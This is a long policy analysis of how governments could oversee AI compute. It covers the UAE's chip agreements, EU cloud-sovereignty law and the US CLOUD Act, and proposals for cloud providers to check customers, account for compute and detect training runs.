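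The UAE presents its promises as a lasting choice. "We are not hedging," Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba said in May 2026. When the United States approved the G42 licence, he said in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (Al Otaiba, 2025) that the approval followed sustained engagement between the two governments and reflected their confidence in each other.

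But confidence between governments is not evidence about G42's customers. BIS justified the July rule partly by the UAE's commitment to export controls, and also by its help in the campaign against Iran and its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States. The last two do not make a data centre better at screening its tenants, though they may be good reasons to reward an ally. An agreement that rests on them could survive or collapse because of relations between the two governments, regardless of compliance.

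Secrecy about the number of chips delivered, the frequency of inspections and the rule on Chinese tenants makes it hard for the public to tell whether the agreement is being enforced. There may be good reasons to withhold security plans, particularly for buildings that Iran has threatened to attack, but those reasons do not apply to these other details.

The UAE also depends on a single supplier, Nvidia. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, warns that turmoil at the company could complicate the Gulf's plans. The UAE's promise to avoid Chinese technology leaves it with fewer alternatives. Its negotiators will have this dependence in mind when the exemption for G42 and Core42 expires in April 2027.

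## The European Union: foreign-owned clouds and conflicting legal demands

Most of the money that Europeans spend on cloud computing goes to American companies. The European Union (EU) is therefore concerned mainly with who the provider is and which government can give it orders, whereas American rules focus on who the customer is. US law may require an American provider to hand over a customer's files from a data centre in Frankfurt even though European law forbids it.

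### Who sells cloud computing in Europe

Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) puts the European cloud market at €61 billion in 2024, of which Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 70 per cent. European providers had about 15 per cent, down from 29 per cent in 2017. Their revenue more than tripled over that period, but the whole market grew sixfold. The two largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, had 2 per cent of the market each. The three American companies now operate over 140 very large data centres in Europe, according to Mobile Europe's *European cloud providers tread water in growing market*.

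Synergy's newer figures are global. ITPro's *Cloud infrastructure spending just hit an eight-year high* puts Amazon's share of the world market in the second quarter of 2026 at 28 per cent, Microsoft's at 20 per cent and Google's at 15 per cent, a combined 63 per cent. Their share is probably higher in Europe partly because the global total includes China, where Chinese companies dominate.

Estimates of the European decline differ. Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* cites an AI Now Institute report in which European providers' share fell from 26 per cent in 2017 to 10 per cent in 2020. The two series presumably define the market differently. Market shares also do not show who owns the buildings or the AI chips.

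### From Dublin to the CLOUD Act

In December 2013, a magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drug investigation. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States but not the emails, which were on a server in Dublin. It argued that the law behind the warrant, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, did not authorise searches abroad. The government replied that there would be no search abroad, because Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails without leaving the United States.

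A district court agreed with the government, but an appeals court sided with Microsoft in July 2016. The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018. Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act the following month, and the government obtained a new warrant under it. The Supreme Court then dismissed the case because there was nothing left to decide.

The CLOUD Act requires providers under US jurisdiction to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. An American parent company that can order its German subsidiary to retrieve a file probably controls that file. A European provider with no American owner may also have to comply if it does enough business in the United States.

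Under the Act, investigators still normally need a warrant to read the contents of someone's files, which means persuading a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime. American intelligence agencies have separate powers to demand data about foreigners, and many European complaints about "the CLOUD Act" are partly about those powers.

The EU has adopted much the same principle for its own investigators. Under its e-evidence regulation, which has applied since August 2026, a prosecutor or judge in one member state can order a provider that offers services in the EU to hand over data, wherever the data is stored. European governments therefore cannot easily object to the principle that control of data matters more than its location. Their stronger objection is that an American court may give European law too little weight.

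### How a provider can challenge a US warrant

The CLOUD Act gives providers 14 days to ask a court to cancel or change a demand. To do so, the provider must reasonably believe that the customer is neither a US person nor a US resident, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying" foreign government. The court then weighs factors such as how important the data is to the investigation, what penalties the provider faces abroad and whether investigators could get the data another way.

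A government qualifies only if it has an agreement with the United States under the Act and gives providers similar rights to object. These agreements let investigators of serious crimes in one country send orders directly to providers in the other, without going through that country's government. The United Kingdom's agreement took effect in October 2022 and Australia's in January 2024. The EU and the United States opened negotiations in 2019 but had not concluded them by mid-2025.

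Without an agreement, a provider can still invoke comity, an older doctrine under which American courts take account of foreign law and foreign governments' interests. But comity gives judges wide discretion, and American courts have often ordered companies to produce documents even when foreign law forbade it.

### What European law forbids

Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, allows European authorities to recognise or enforce a foreign order to disclose such data only if the order is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. Under such a treaty, American investigators, for example, ask German authorities to obtain the data under German law. This often takes months.

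Article 48 leaves the GDPR's other legal grounds for transferring data in place. For example, the GDPR allows some transfers for important reasons of public interest, but EU or member state law must recognise that interest. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, reads these exceptions narrowly. An unlawful transfer can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

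Article 32 of the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to take adequate technical, legal and organisational measures to prevent foreign governments from getting non-personal data held in the EU if that would conflict with EU or member-state law. Such data could include the weights of an AI model or a factory's machine logs.

Like Article 48, Article 32 prefers orders based on international agreements, but it also sets out what happens when there is none. If obeying the foreign order would risk a conflict with European law, the provider may disclose the data only if all these conditions hold:

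- the foreign legal system requires the order to be specific and to give reasons showing that it is proportionate;
- a foreign court can review the provider's reasoned objection;
- that court can take due account of the interests that European law protects.

The provider must then disclose as little as the order permits. It must also tell the customer before disclosing the data, unless the request is for law enforcement and must stay secret to be effective.

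### A warrant for files in Frankfurt

Suppose an American company owns the H100 data centre from the earlier example and runs it in Frankfurt through a German subsidiary. US prosecutors suspect an American medical scanner manufacturer of bribing staff at the German hospital group, one of the four customers. They want the scanners' maintenance logs, which contain no personal data, and the group's emails with the manufacturer.

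The prosecutors obtain a warrant and serve it on the parent company in the United States. The parent can instruct its subsidiary to copy the files, so it cannot refuse on the ground that they are stored in Frankfurt. The parent's lawyers may first suggest that the prosecutors ask the hospital group directly, which US Justice Department guidance recommends for business customers unless it would compromise the investigation. That could happen here, because the suspects work at the hospital.

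If there is still no agreement covering Germany, the parent cannot use the CLOUD Act's procedure for objecting. It has to argue comity instead, pointing to Article 48, the possible fine and the prosecutors' option of asking the German authorities for the data. The prosecutors will reply that the treaty route is slow and that the crime concerns an American company. If the judge sides with them, the parent can appeal, but refusing to comply would put it in contempt of court.

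European law treats the emails and the logs differently. No treaty supports the demand for the emails, so the subsidiary would need one of the GDPR's narrow exceptions to hand them over. The demand for the logs might meet the Data Act's three conditions, since the warrant is specific, a judge has reviewed the objection, and comity lets the judge consider European interests. The company could perhaps disclose the logs lawfully, but it risks a fine in Germany if it discloses the emails and a penalty in the United States if it withholds them.

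The hospital group may not know about any of this, because an American court can forbid the provider from telling its customer about a warrant. The group could not then object, and the German regulator would be unlikely to find out.

Encryption could change the outcome if the hospital group alone held the keys, because the provider would have only unreadable files to hand over. This works well for storage but is harder for computing, since a chip normally has to work on decrypted data. Some processors, including the H100, can isolate the data they are processing from the provider's staff, but the customer has to trust the manufacturer's design.

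### Microsoft's answer to the French Senate

On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. The senators asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without the French authorities' agreement. He said he could not, but that this had never happened. He also said Microsoft contested requests without a proper legal basis.

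His answer confirmed what the CLOUD Act already implied, and a lawyer for Amazon or Google could hardly have answered differently. The statement that it had never happened is better evidence of how large the risk is, though outsiders cannot easily check it because some warrants are secret. A public body might accept a small risk of disclosure for a town's parking records but not for its hospital patients' records.

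### France's ownership limits

France already has a label, SecNumCloud, for cloud services that should be safe from foreign orders. Its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards the label to services that meet its security requirements, which since 2022 have included limits on ownership. No company based outside the EU may hold more than 24 per cent of the provider's capital or voting rights, and all such companies together may hold no more than 39 per cent.

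A provider with one American shareholder at 24 per cent and another at 15 would just qualify. A provider with three American shareholders at 14 per cent each would not, because their combined 42 per cent would be too high, even though none of them would be close to controlling the company. The provider must also have its head office in the EU and keep customers' data there. With some exceptions, French law requires state bodies to use services with this kind of protection for particularly sensitive data.

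The limits make it much harder for an American court to claim that an American parent controls the data, but they still allow the provider to use American software. S3NS, which the French defence group Thales controls, runs Google's cloud software in France and obtained the label in December 2025. A US warrant served on Google should not produce S3NS's customer data, but S3NS would have a problem if Google stopped supplying updates.

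### The dispute over a European certificate

France wanted similar protection across the EU. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been drafting a certification scheme for cloud services, the EUCS, since 2020. Later drafts required providers seeking the highest level of certification to have their headquarters in the EU and be free of foreign control. France, Italy and Spain supported such requirements, while the Netherlands, Ireland and several other states feared the rules would exclude the best services and annoy the United States.

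A March 2024 draft replaced the ownership requirements with disclosure of where providers keep data and which countries' laws apply to them. Supporters of the change thought that trade and foreign policy should not be decided through a cybersecurity certificate. Airbus, Orange, Deutsche Telekom and other European companies protested that a certificate without the ownership requirements would not protect customers from foreign laws.

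Both arguments had merit, because an American-owned cloud can be very secure against hackers and still have to obey an American warrant. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has now separated the two issues. Its proposed regulation, the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), would set rules on foreign control, while the EUCS would deal with technical security. The EUCS had still not been adopted when the Commission published the proposal and announced in it that work on the scheme would resume.

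### American companies' "sovereign" clouds

American providers have responded with services designed to reassure European customers. Amazon opened a separate European cloud in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026, with its own German companies and staff in the EU. Microsoft announced in June 2025 that European staff would control remote access to some of its systems and that customers could hold their own encryption keys. Google and Microsoft also license their software to European operators such as S3NS.

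These arrangements offer different protection. In Amazon's case, the American parent still owns the operator, so a US court could order the parent to use whatever control it has over the operator. Local staff might refuse to carry out the order, and customer-held keys might make the data useless, but the parent would still be under US jurisdiction. With a licensed operator, the American company should have no access to the data, so a court could order it to do less.

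Besides the disclosure of their data, customers of foreign-owned clouds risk losing service. In May 2025, press reports said that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said that it had not stopped its services to the court. Encryption would not have helped in such a case, because it does not keep a service running.

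### Four levels of assurance

The Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026. It would create four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services that public bodies buy. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the criteria, and Mondaq's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* summarises the top level:

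| Level | Can a non-EU company control the provider? | Other main requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Provider, infrastructure and customer data in the EU | The provider, then a national authority |
| 2 | Yes, with safeguards | Staff and technical support also in the EU | An independent auditor, then a national authority |
| 3 | Only if the Commission recognises its country | Staff are EU citizens | As for level 2 |
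| 4 | Probably not | Full control over the software supply chain | As for level 2 |

Small and medium-sized providers need no national approval at level 1. At the first three levels, a public body can ask for its data to be kept outside the EU.

One Level 1 condition depends on foreign law. A provider under foreign control must show that its home country does not require it to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has such a reporting rule, so the condition probably excludes Chinese-owned providers even from the lowest level.

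At level 2, a foreign-controlled provider must show that it has prevented its home government from getting customer data or disrupting the service. It must also show that its parent cannot make it apply foreign sanctions or similar measures, unless these are legitimate under European or national law. Data generated by using the service may not be used to train AI systems that foreign companies operate.

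An American-owned provider may be unable to meet these conditions while US law applies to its parent. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the CLOUD Act made the stricter levels "difficult to reach", according to a Mondaq analysis. But the same analysis suggests that companies with separate European operations and encryption might reach level 2 or even level 3. Whether they do will depend on whether auditors accept that a provider has "prevented" access when a court can still order access but the provider has no readable data to hand over.

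For level 3, the Commission could recognise countries whose companies may apply. (The annex cites the wrong article for this procedure, which is in Article 18.) To be recognised, a country must have adequate data protection, and its powers over providers must not conflict with the Data Act's rules on lawful access. It must have no power to make providers disrupt services or apply sanctions that European law does not accept, and it must not impede the supply of up-to-date technology. It must also give European cloud companies access to its market and public contracts.

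The United States could argue that CLOUD Act warrants satisfy the Data Act's conditions, for the reasons that applied to the scanner logs. US sanctions and export controls are a greater obstacle, because they let the government stop an American company from serving a foreign customer. The United States would probably still not qualify even if Congress repealed the CLOUD Act.

The criteria cover software but explicitly exclude hardware, so a provider at the highest level could run entirely on Nvidia chips, which remain subject to US export controls even in Europe. The exclusion is realistic, since a European cloud without American chips could do little advanced AI work, but it means that "sovereignty" under these criteria does not include independence from American hardware.

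### What public bodies would have to buy

Each member state would have a year from the law's entry into force to assess which public activities contribute to "the preservation of public order" in areas such as health, energy, defence and justice. It would assign each of these activities to level 2, 3 or 4, and the Commission could overrule a level it found inadequate. All other public bodies would have to use at least level 1. A body that had to change providers would have up to 12 months to do so.

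If the hospital group in the Frankfurt example were a public body and Germany assigned its work to level 3, it could not renew its contract with an American-owned provider unless an exception applied. A private group could choose its own provider, although the Commission could later require private companies in critical sectors to assess and reduce their risks.

None of this would affect the other three customers. The criteria for the first two levels cover the provider, its staff, its subcontractors and its software, and do not restrict whom else it serves. An approved provider could store patient records for the hospital and rent 1,000 H100s to the Beijing company's subsidiary in the same building, as long as it kept the two customers' data separate and complied with the US rule on remote access.

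Providers would apply to the authority in the EU country where they have their main establishment. Other countries' authorities could object, and the Commission would settle disputes. This could concentrate decisions about American companies in the few small countries that host their European headquarters. The GDPR has a similar arrangement, and critics have long accused Ireland of being slow to act against the companies based there.

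The Commission has already tried a related system in its own purchasing. The European Commission's *Sovereign cloud framework explained* (2026) describes a tender that combined minimum levels with an overall score on 48 criteria. These include how well a service is shielded from non-EU authorities, which heise online's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* calls a direct response to the CLOUD Act and similar laws. A score lets a provider offset a weakness in one area with strength in another, but the proposed law would require it to meet every criterion for its level.

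### Objections from both directions

American industry objects that the proposal is protectionist. Peters (2026) makes this case on behalf of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon and Google, in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) finds that several European stakeholders support the proposal and that those who call it discriminatory are mostly from outside the EU.

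The Commission replies that the framework does not discriminate and keeps the market open to companies from partner countries that meet the criteria. This answer is reasonable for level 1, which American companies can reach by operating in Europe, but weaker for level 3, where the same company with the same servers would fail because of its parent's nationality. The Commission could defend that test under international procurement rules, which allow exceptions to protect public order. The proposal repeatedly uses the phrase "public order", which suggests that the Commission had this defence in mind.

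The Commission argues that one European framework is better than a different one in each country. But member states would carry out their own risk assessments, so a tax office might need level 2 in one country and level 4 in another unless the Commission intervened.

Cost is a more practical objection. Public bodies would have to move data, retrain staff and perhaps pay more for services with fewer features, while providers would pay for their own audits and annual reviews. The Commission expects that lower overall IT costs and faster purchasing will offset the expense for public bodies. This forecast assumes that European providers can match the prices of companies many times their size.

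The proposal also lets a public body choose an unapproved service if approved ones would have a "disproportionate cost". The article gives no percentage, so a buyer that wants to keep its American provider could more easily argue that the approved services cost too much. Other exceptions apply if no suitable approved service exists or if a similar tender in the past year attracted no suitable bids.

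Some supporters of European technology therefore think the proposal is too weak. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion and Warso, 2026) judges it more likely to preserve the status quo than to help build an open European alternative. Techzine's *EU cloud plans in CADA are ambitious, but spare the US* points to the cost exception and finds no explicit barriers to the large American companies. The article overlooks the bar on foreign control at level 3, but the bar will have little effect if governments assign few activities to that level. The Commission estimates that only about 1 per cent of public services need level 4.

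As of December 2026, the proposal is not yet law. The European Parliamentary Research Service still listed it as a proposal on 18 November, and the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, can both amend it. The target for adoption is late 2027. On that schedule, national risk assessments would be due in late 2028, and some public bodies could keep their current providers until late 2029.

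### Energy reports without customers

The EU does collect information about individual data centres, but for environmental reasons. The Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires sites of at least 500 kilowatts to report yearly to a European database, unless they are used only for defence or civil protection. The reports cover electricity and water use, renewable energy, reused heat, server and storage capacity, and data traffic. The public sees only totals for each country and for the EU.

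Most sites with enough chips to exceed the limit in the American rule on remote access have to file one of these reports, since the 758 H100s required draw slightly more than 500 kilowatts. But the report identifies the site's owner and operator, not its tenants. If a Beijing company's subsidiary replaced a German university in June and used the same chips as heavily, the annual figures would look the same.

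The figures also do not show what the chips did, because training a model and running one can use the same amount of electricity over a year. Hourly readings might reveal some differences. Water use is an even poorer guide because it depends on the cooling system and the weather, so a site in Spain may use far more than one in Finland for the same work.

The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would have the Commission monitor how much computing capacity the EU has and how much it needs. This would help governments plan power lines and find regions with too few data centres, but it would add no information about customers. The EU's AI Act makes a model's developer, not the data centre, responsible for reporting how much computing goes into the model.

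## Proposals to oversee AI training through cloud providers

The European Union's energy reports identify data centres but not their customers, and most governments have no routine way to learn who is training a large AI model. Since 2023, researchers have proposed using cloud providers' records to find out. To bill customers, providers already track how many chips each one rents and for how long.

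Computing power is easier to oversee than the other inputs to AI because it depends on physical equipment. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset, but a large training run needs thousands of chips, which inspectors can count and providers can switch off. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can train the most advanced models, and that they do so only once or twice a year. A rule based on computing power could therefore exempt almost everyone else.

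### Customer checks above a threshold

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the United States make providers check any customer, American or foreign, whose computing passes a threshold. They suggested starting at the amount used to train leading models of the time, such as GPT-4. (The customer-identification proposal of January 2024 has no minimum size but covers only foreigners.)

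The checks would go further than those in the later US proposal. A company would supply proof of incorporation and lists of directors and board members. Its owners and key staff would give their nationality, date of birth and an official identification number. The provider would ask what the computing was for, look into anyone who sublet it, and watch for use that did not match the stated purpose. It would report to the government any customer that fitted a "high-risk" profile, such as one with strong ties to a country of concern, unclear funding or a request for far more computing than leading models normally need.

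Providers would keep a running total of each customer's computing use, with warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expect few customers to reach it unexpectedly, because most use either far less computing power or far more. Orders large enough to reach the threshold cost tens of millions of dollars, and customers usually negotiate them with a sales team.

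None of the four customers in the earlier example would be checked soon. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, cites an estimate that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Beijing company's subsidiary, with 1,000 H100s at 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak, would need about 614 days to use that much. The first warning would come after ten months. Yet the same customer exceeds the 12,000,000 TPP limit in the US remote-access rule on its first day.

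The difference reflects Egan and Heim's aims. They opposed a general ban on Chinese customers because a provider can end a rental at any time, but nobody can recall an exported chip. They would have required a licence only for companies on the Entity List and used the checks to learn whether wider limits were necessary.

The comparison with banks also suggests that companies may ignore reporting rules until regulators enforce them. American banks had to report large cash transactions from 1972, but many did not until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. Reporting then rose sharply, and so did customers' attempts to avoid it. Enforcement also needs staff. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, report that the Trump administration requested $450 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for the 2027 fiscal year, but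 they think this would still leave it short of resources.

They rate thorough customer checks as moderately effective, which is a judgement and not a measured error rate. Corporate filings can expose a hidden parent company before a sale, but they do not show what the customer does afterwards. Heim and colleagues add that AI may make it easier to forge the documents. The checks mainly affect the privacy of owners and directors, since the provider does not need to see the customer's code or data.

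### Four jobs for a cloud provider

In 2024, Heim and colleagues included these checks in a broader scheme that gives providers four jobs, the first of which is security. Providers already have guards, locks and firewalls, which can stop most opportunistic thieves but probably not hackers working for a government. Heim and colleagues want stricter standards wherever a provider holds the weights of a frontier model.

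The second job is keeping records of who used how much computing. The records would help investigators after an accident, and anonymous totals would let governments track changes in demand. The third job is verification, which means using such information to check what customers claim. For example, if a developer said it had trained several small models, the provider could check whether the pattern of use was consistent with one large run.

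Finally, providers would help with enforcement. They might refuse to start a large run until the developer proved that it had notified the government, or slow down a suspicious job during an investigation. Providers can easily close an account, but they cannot currently block one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data.

Under the scheme, providers would normally keep the records and report to the government only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation or when a law required a report. The arrangement resembles airline security, in which a private company checks passengers' identities and can refuse to let them board. Regulators would need to supervise the providers through spot checks and possibly licences. Heim and colleagues describe their paper as a starting point for debate, not a finished policy.

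### What Microsoft learned from its own records

A 2025 case gives some idea of how much a provider can discover without reading its customers' files. In August the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft reviewed its own accounts, internal documents and staff messages, and said it did not look at the customer's content. In September its president, Brad Smith, said the review had supported parts of the report, including details of the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft disabled some of the services the unit used.

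Microsoft's 2025 review of allegations that an Israeli military intelligence unit stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on its cloud supports the claim that providers can verify some allegations from business records and then act on them. It is weaker evidence that providers can discover misuse unprompted. In May 2025, an earlier Microsoft review had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken the company's terms. Microsoft began the later review because journalists had reported the allegations from their own sources, and the unit reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere before Microsoft acted.

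Microsoft's staff had also corresponded with the customer, an advantage that an automated service would lack. The dispute was mainly about stored recordings, so it does not show whether a provider could recognise a training run.

### Adding up a customer's computing

Two technical methods are meant to answer that question. Compute accounting estimates how much computing a customer has used. In its simplest form, the provider multiplies four numbers:

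Computing used = chips × peak speed of each chip × seconds rented × share of peak speed achieved

A cloud provider can estimate the computation a customer has used by multiplying the number of chips, the hours they ran, each chip's peak speed and the fraction of that speed achieved. The bill shows the number of chips and hours, and the chip's specification gives the peak speed. The provider has to assume the fraction achieved unless it measures it, using counters on the chips or data on memory traffic and power. Power data need careful calibration because power use does not rise in proportion to the work done.

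If a customer's total computing use with a provider is below the threshold, the provider can tell that no single job on its servers crossed it, even without knowing what the customer was doing. If the total is above the threshold, the provider still has to find out whether one job was responsible. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as much computing as the final training run, because developers experiment first. A customer with a total of 10²⁶ FLOP might therefore have used as little as 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the final run.

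Estimates also depend heavily on the peak performance assumed for the chips. Heim and colleagues calculate that reaching 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes around 60,000 H100s running at 34 per cent of their peak. At the same percentage, the figure is about 38,000 based on the 16-bit peak of the faster H100 and about 50,000 based on that of the slower version. A provider that knows exactly which chips it rented out can avoid much of this uncertainty.

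Regulators must also decide which operations count towards a compute threshold. During training, chips often repeat calculations because storing the earlier results would take too much memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes "model FLOP", which counts only unique operations, from "hardware FLOP", which includes repeats. Unless a law specifies which measure its threshold uses, counts for the same training run could differ by 50%.

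Those two papers use accounting for a more ambitious purpose, to show that a data centre had no room for a secret training run. An inspector would add up all the site's declared and verified uses and check that they account for nearly everything its chips could have done. But if a site's 10,000 H100s performed 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year and the operator declared only 8.3 × 10²⁵, the gap could be innocent repeated computation or a hidden run of 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the estimate for GPT-4. The inspector would have to rerun part of the declared work to find out which.

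Future chips might produce better records of the computing they do. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a secure processor that would attach a "receipt" to each intermediate result, recording the computing used to produce it. The next chip would add the computing it did, so the finished model would come with a total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the wider framework as still at an early stage of design.

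Accounting from bills currently has the clearest privacy advantage of these methods, because the provider already holds the data. Its accuracy in practice is less certain. Avellar and Grunewald rate audits of the computing supplied to each customer as moderately effective, but they class such audits as new to export control, so there is no enforcement record to judge them by.

### Telling training from other work

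Workload classification means trying to identify what kind of job a customer is running without reading its code or data. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider first list the clusters it rents out that could train a frontier model, then record what known jobs look like on them. The provider would ask customers renting these clusters what they were using them for and compare the answers with an automatic classification. Staff would follow up unclear cases.

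Early results were promising. A classifier trained on more than 3,000 jobs at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was 95 per cent accurate at distinguishing ten kinds of AI model. But researchers had run most of the jobs in such studies themselves, on few types of equipment, and nobody was trying to mislead the classifiers. Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer.

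Two experiments tested disguised training as well. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including temperature, power, memory use and data traffic. They took the readings once a second during 1,404 runs of training, inference and unrelated work such as video processing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around a chip's power cables and recorded changes in the current for five seconds at a time.

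| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Nine readings from the chip | Current in the power cables |
| Hardware | Nine chip models, up to eight chips at once | One H200 |
| Task | Training or not training | Training, inference or non-AI work |
| Overall accuracy | 98.2% | 97% |
| Hardest disguised training detected | 43–87% | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
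| Main condition | Nobody falsifies the readings | The inspector can reach the hardware |

Both methods work because training involves more than running a model. The chip also has to calculate how each of the model's weights should change, which takes about twice as much computing as producing an answer, and then update them. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four ways of disguising training, which cut its speed by 28 to 69 per cent. For a run that costs tens of millions of dollars, this slowdown might be a better deterrent than the classifier.

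Rahman and Tajdari report that their classifier was 98.2 per cent accurate, but most of its alarms could be false if few of a provider's customers were training models. It recognised 98.9 per cent of training but wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other work. If a provider checked 1,000 customers once and 20 of them were training models, it would flag all or nearly all of the 20 and about 30 of the other 980, so three in five alarms would be false. In the experiment most alarms were correct, partly because most of the runs were training.

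Each classification covers only 30 seconds, so a provider could reduce random errors by combining many of them. It could also raise the level of certainty needed for an alarm, at the risk of missing more training. Neither step would help much with an unusual but innocent job that consistently looks like training. It is therefore more sensible for a provider to respond to an alarm by asking the customer about the job than by closing the account.

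The results for disguised training need the same caution. The lowest figures come from tests in which the classifier had never seen that form of disguise, and in Rahman and Tajdari's tests the opponent had also studied an earlier version of the classifier. They found training across several chips much easier to recognise, and detected at least 99.6 per cent of it. This is encouraging because frontier training runs use tens of thousands of chips, but the largest test used only eight.

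The power-cable experiment covered only a single chip and models with 4 to 21 billion weights. Every recording of training included a complete update of the weights, but a longer training step might not fit into five seconds. The method would also require inspectors to install equipment and probably to monitor it continuously on site.

Control of the readings matters as much as the classifier. In an ordinary rental, the provider manages the software underneath the customer's and can read the chip directly. In a "bare metal" rental, the customer runs all the software on the server, so the readings would pass through software the customer controls. Rahman and Tajdari say that monitoring someone who controls the whole machine would require tamper-proof readings, a signed connection to the inspector and protected monitoring software. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared,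 Ganji and colleagues, 2026) explores measurements of timing and memory for cases where neither the chip nor its host is trustworthy. These measurements offer statistical signs of use and would complement other checks.

### Checking where a chip is

Location checks test whether a chip is still where its owner says it is. In the method that Avellar and Grunewald describe, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times its reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the reply arrives within one millisecond, the chip is probably no more than 100 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel there and back. The chip cannot be more than 150 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light.

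A server in Singapore could therefore confirm that a chip was near Johor and not in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, but it could not easily tell Johor from Singapore. A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far away, since an overloaded network could also cause it. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective and not invasive, but it gives little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

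They recommend using it for routine checks and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. Inspections have weaknesses too. American prosecutors alleged in 2026 that three men connected with the server maker Super Micro had used dummy servers to deceive inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to test whether equipment works, and suggest asking owners to return randomly chosen chips at short notice.

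The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on exported advanced chips. It does not appear to have become law as of early December 2026, although Congress could still pass it on its own or as part of another bill. Nvidia already requires some Asian buyers to use tracking software, as the Malaysian case showed.

A location check would show the same location for all four customers in the Johor data centre, because their chips are in the same building. It could reveal that someone had shipped the Beijing subsidiary's 1,000 chips to China, but not that the subsidiary was using them remotely from China while they stayed in Johor. Governments worried about chip rental also need customer records.

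### The thresholds in law

Several governments have adopted or proposed duties based on the size of a training run, but they have mostly given those duties to developers.

| Measure | Threshold | Who reports or acts | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, training | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Developer | Revoked in January 2025 |
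| Executive Order 14110, clusters | 10²⁰ operations a second, with fast internal connections | Cluster's owner | Revoked in January 2025 |
| BIS reporting rule, September 2024 | 10²⁶ operations, or a cluster of 10²⁰ a second | US developers and cluster owners | Proposed, never finalised |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Developer | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Developer | In force |
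| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Developer | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The order's duties for developers and cluster owners were separate from its instruction about foreign cloud customers. Cluster owners had to report each cluster's location and computing power, but not who rented it. BIS proposed turning these duties into quarterly reporting requirements for American companies. When President Trump revoked the order, he also revoked the instruction on which the proposal was based.

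The two thresholds in the order did not match well. The cluster threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second corresponds to about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. But 38,000 H100s can complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, as calculated above. The owner of that smaller cluster would not have had to report it, so the government would have had to rely on the developer to report the run. Heim and colleagues also noted that the law behind these duties let the government demand information but did not establish continuing supervision.

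The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. This threshold is one-tenth of the American ones, and a developer using 1,000 H100s at 40 per cent of peak would reach it in 292 days. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. According to Rahman, the developer must also evaluate the model's safety and test it against deliberate misuse. This part of the Act does not require cloud providers to confirm the developer's compute figure.

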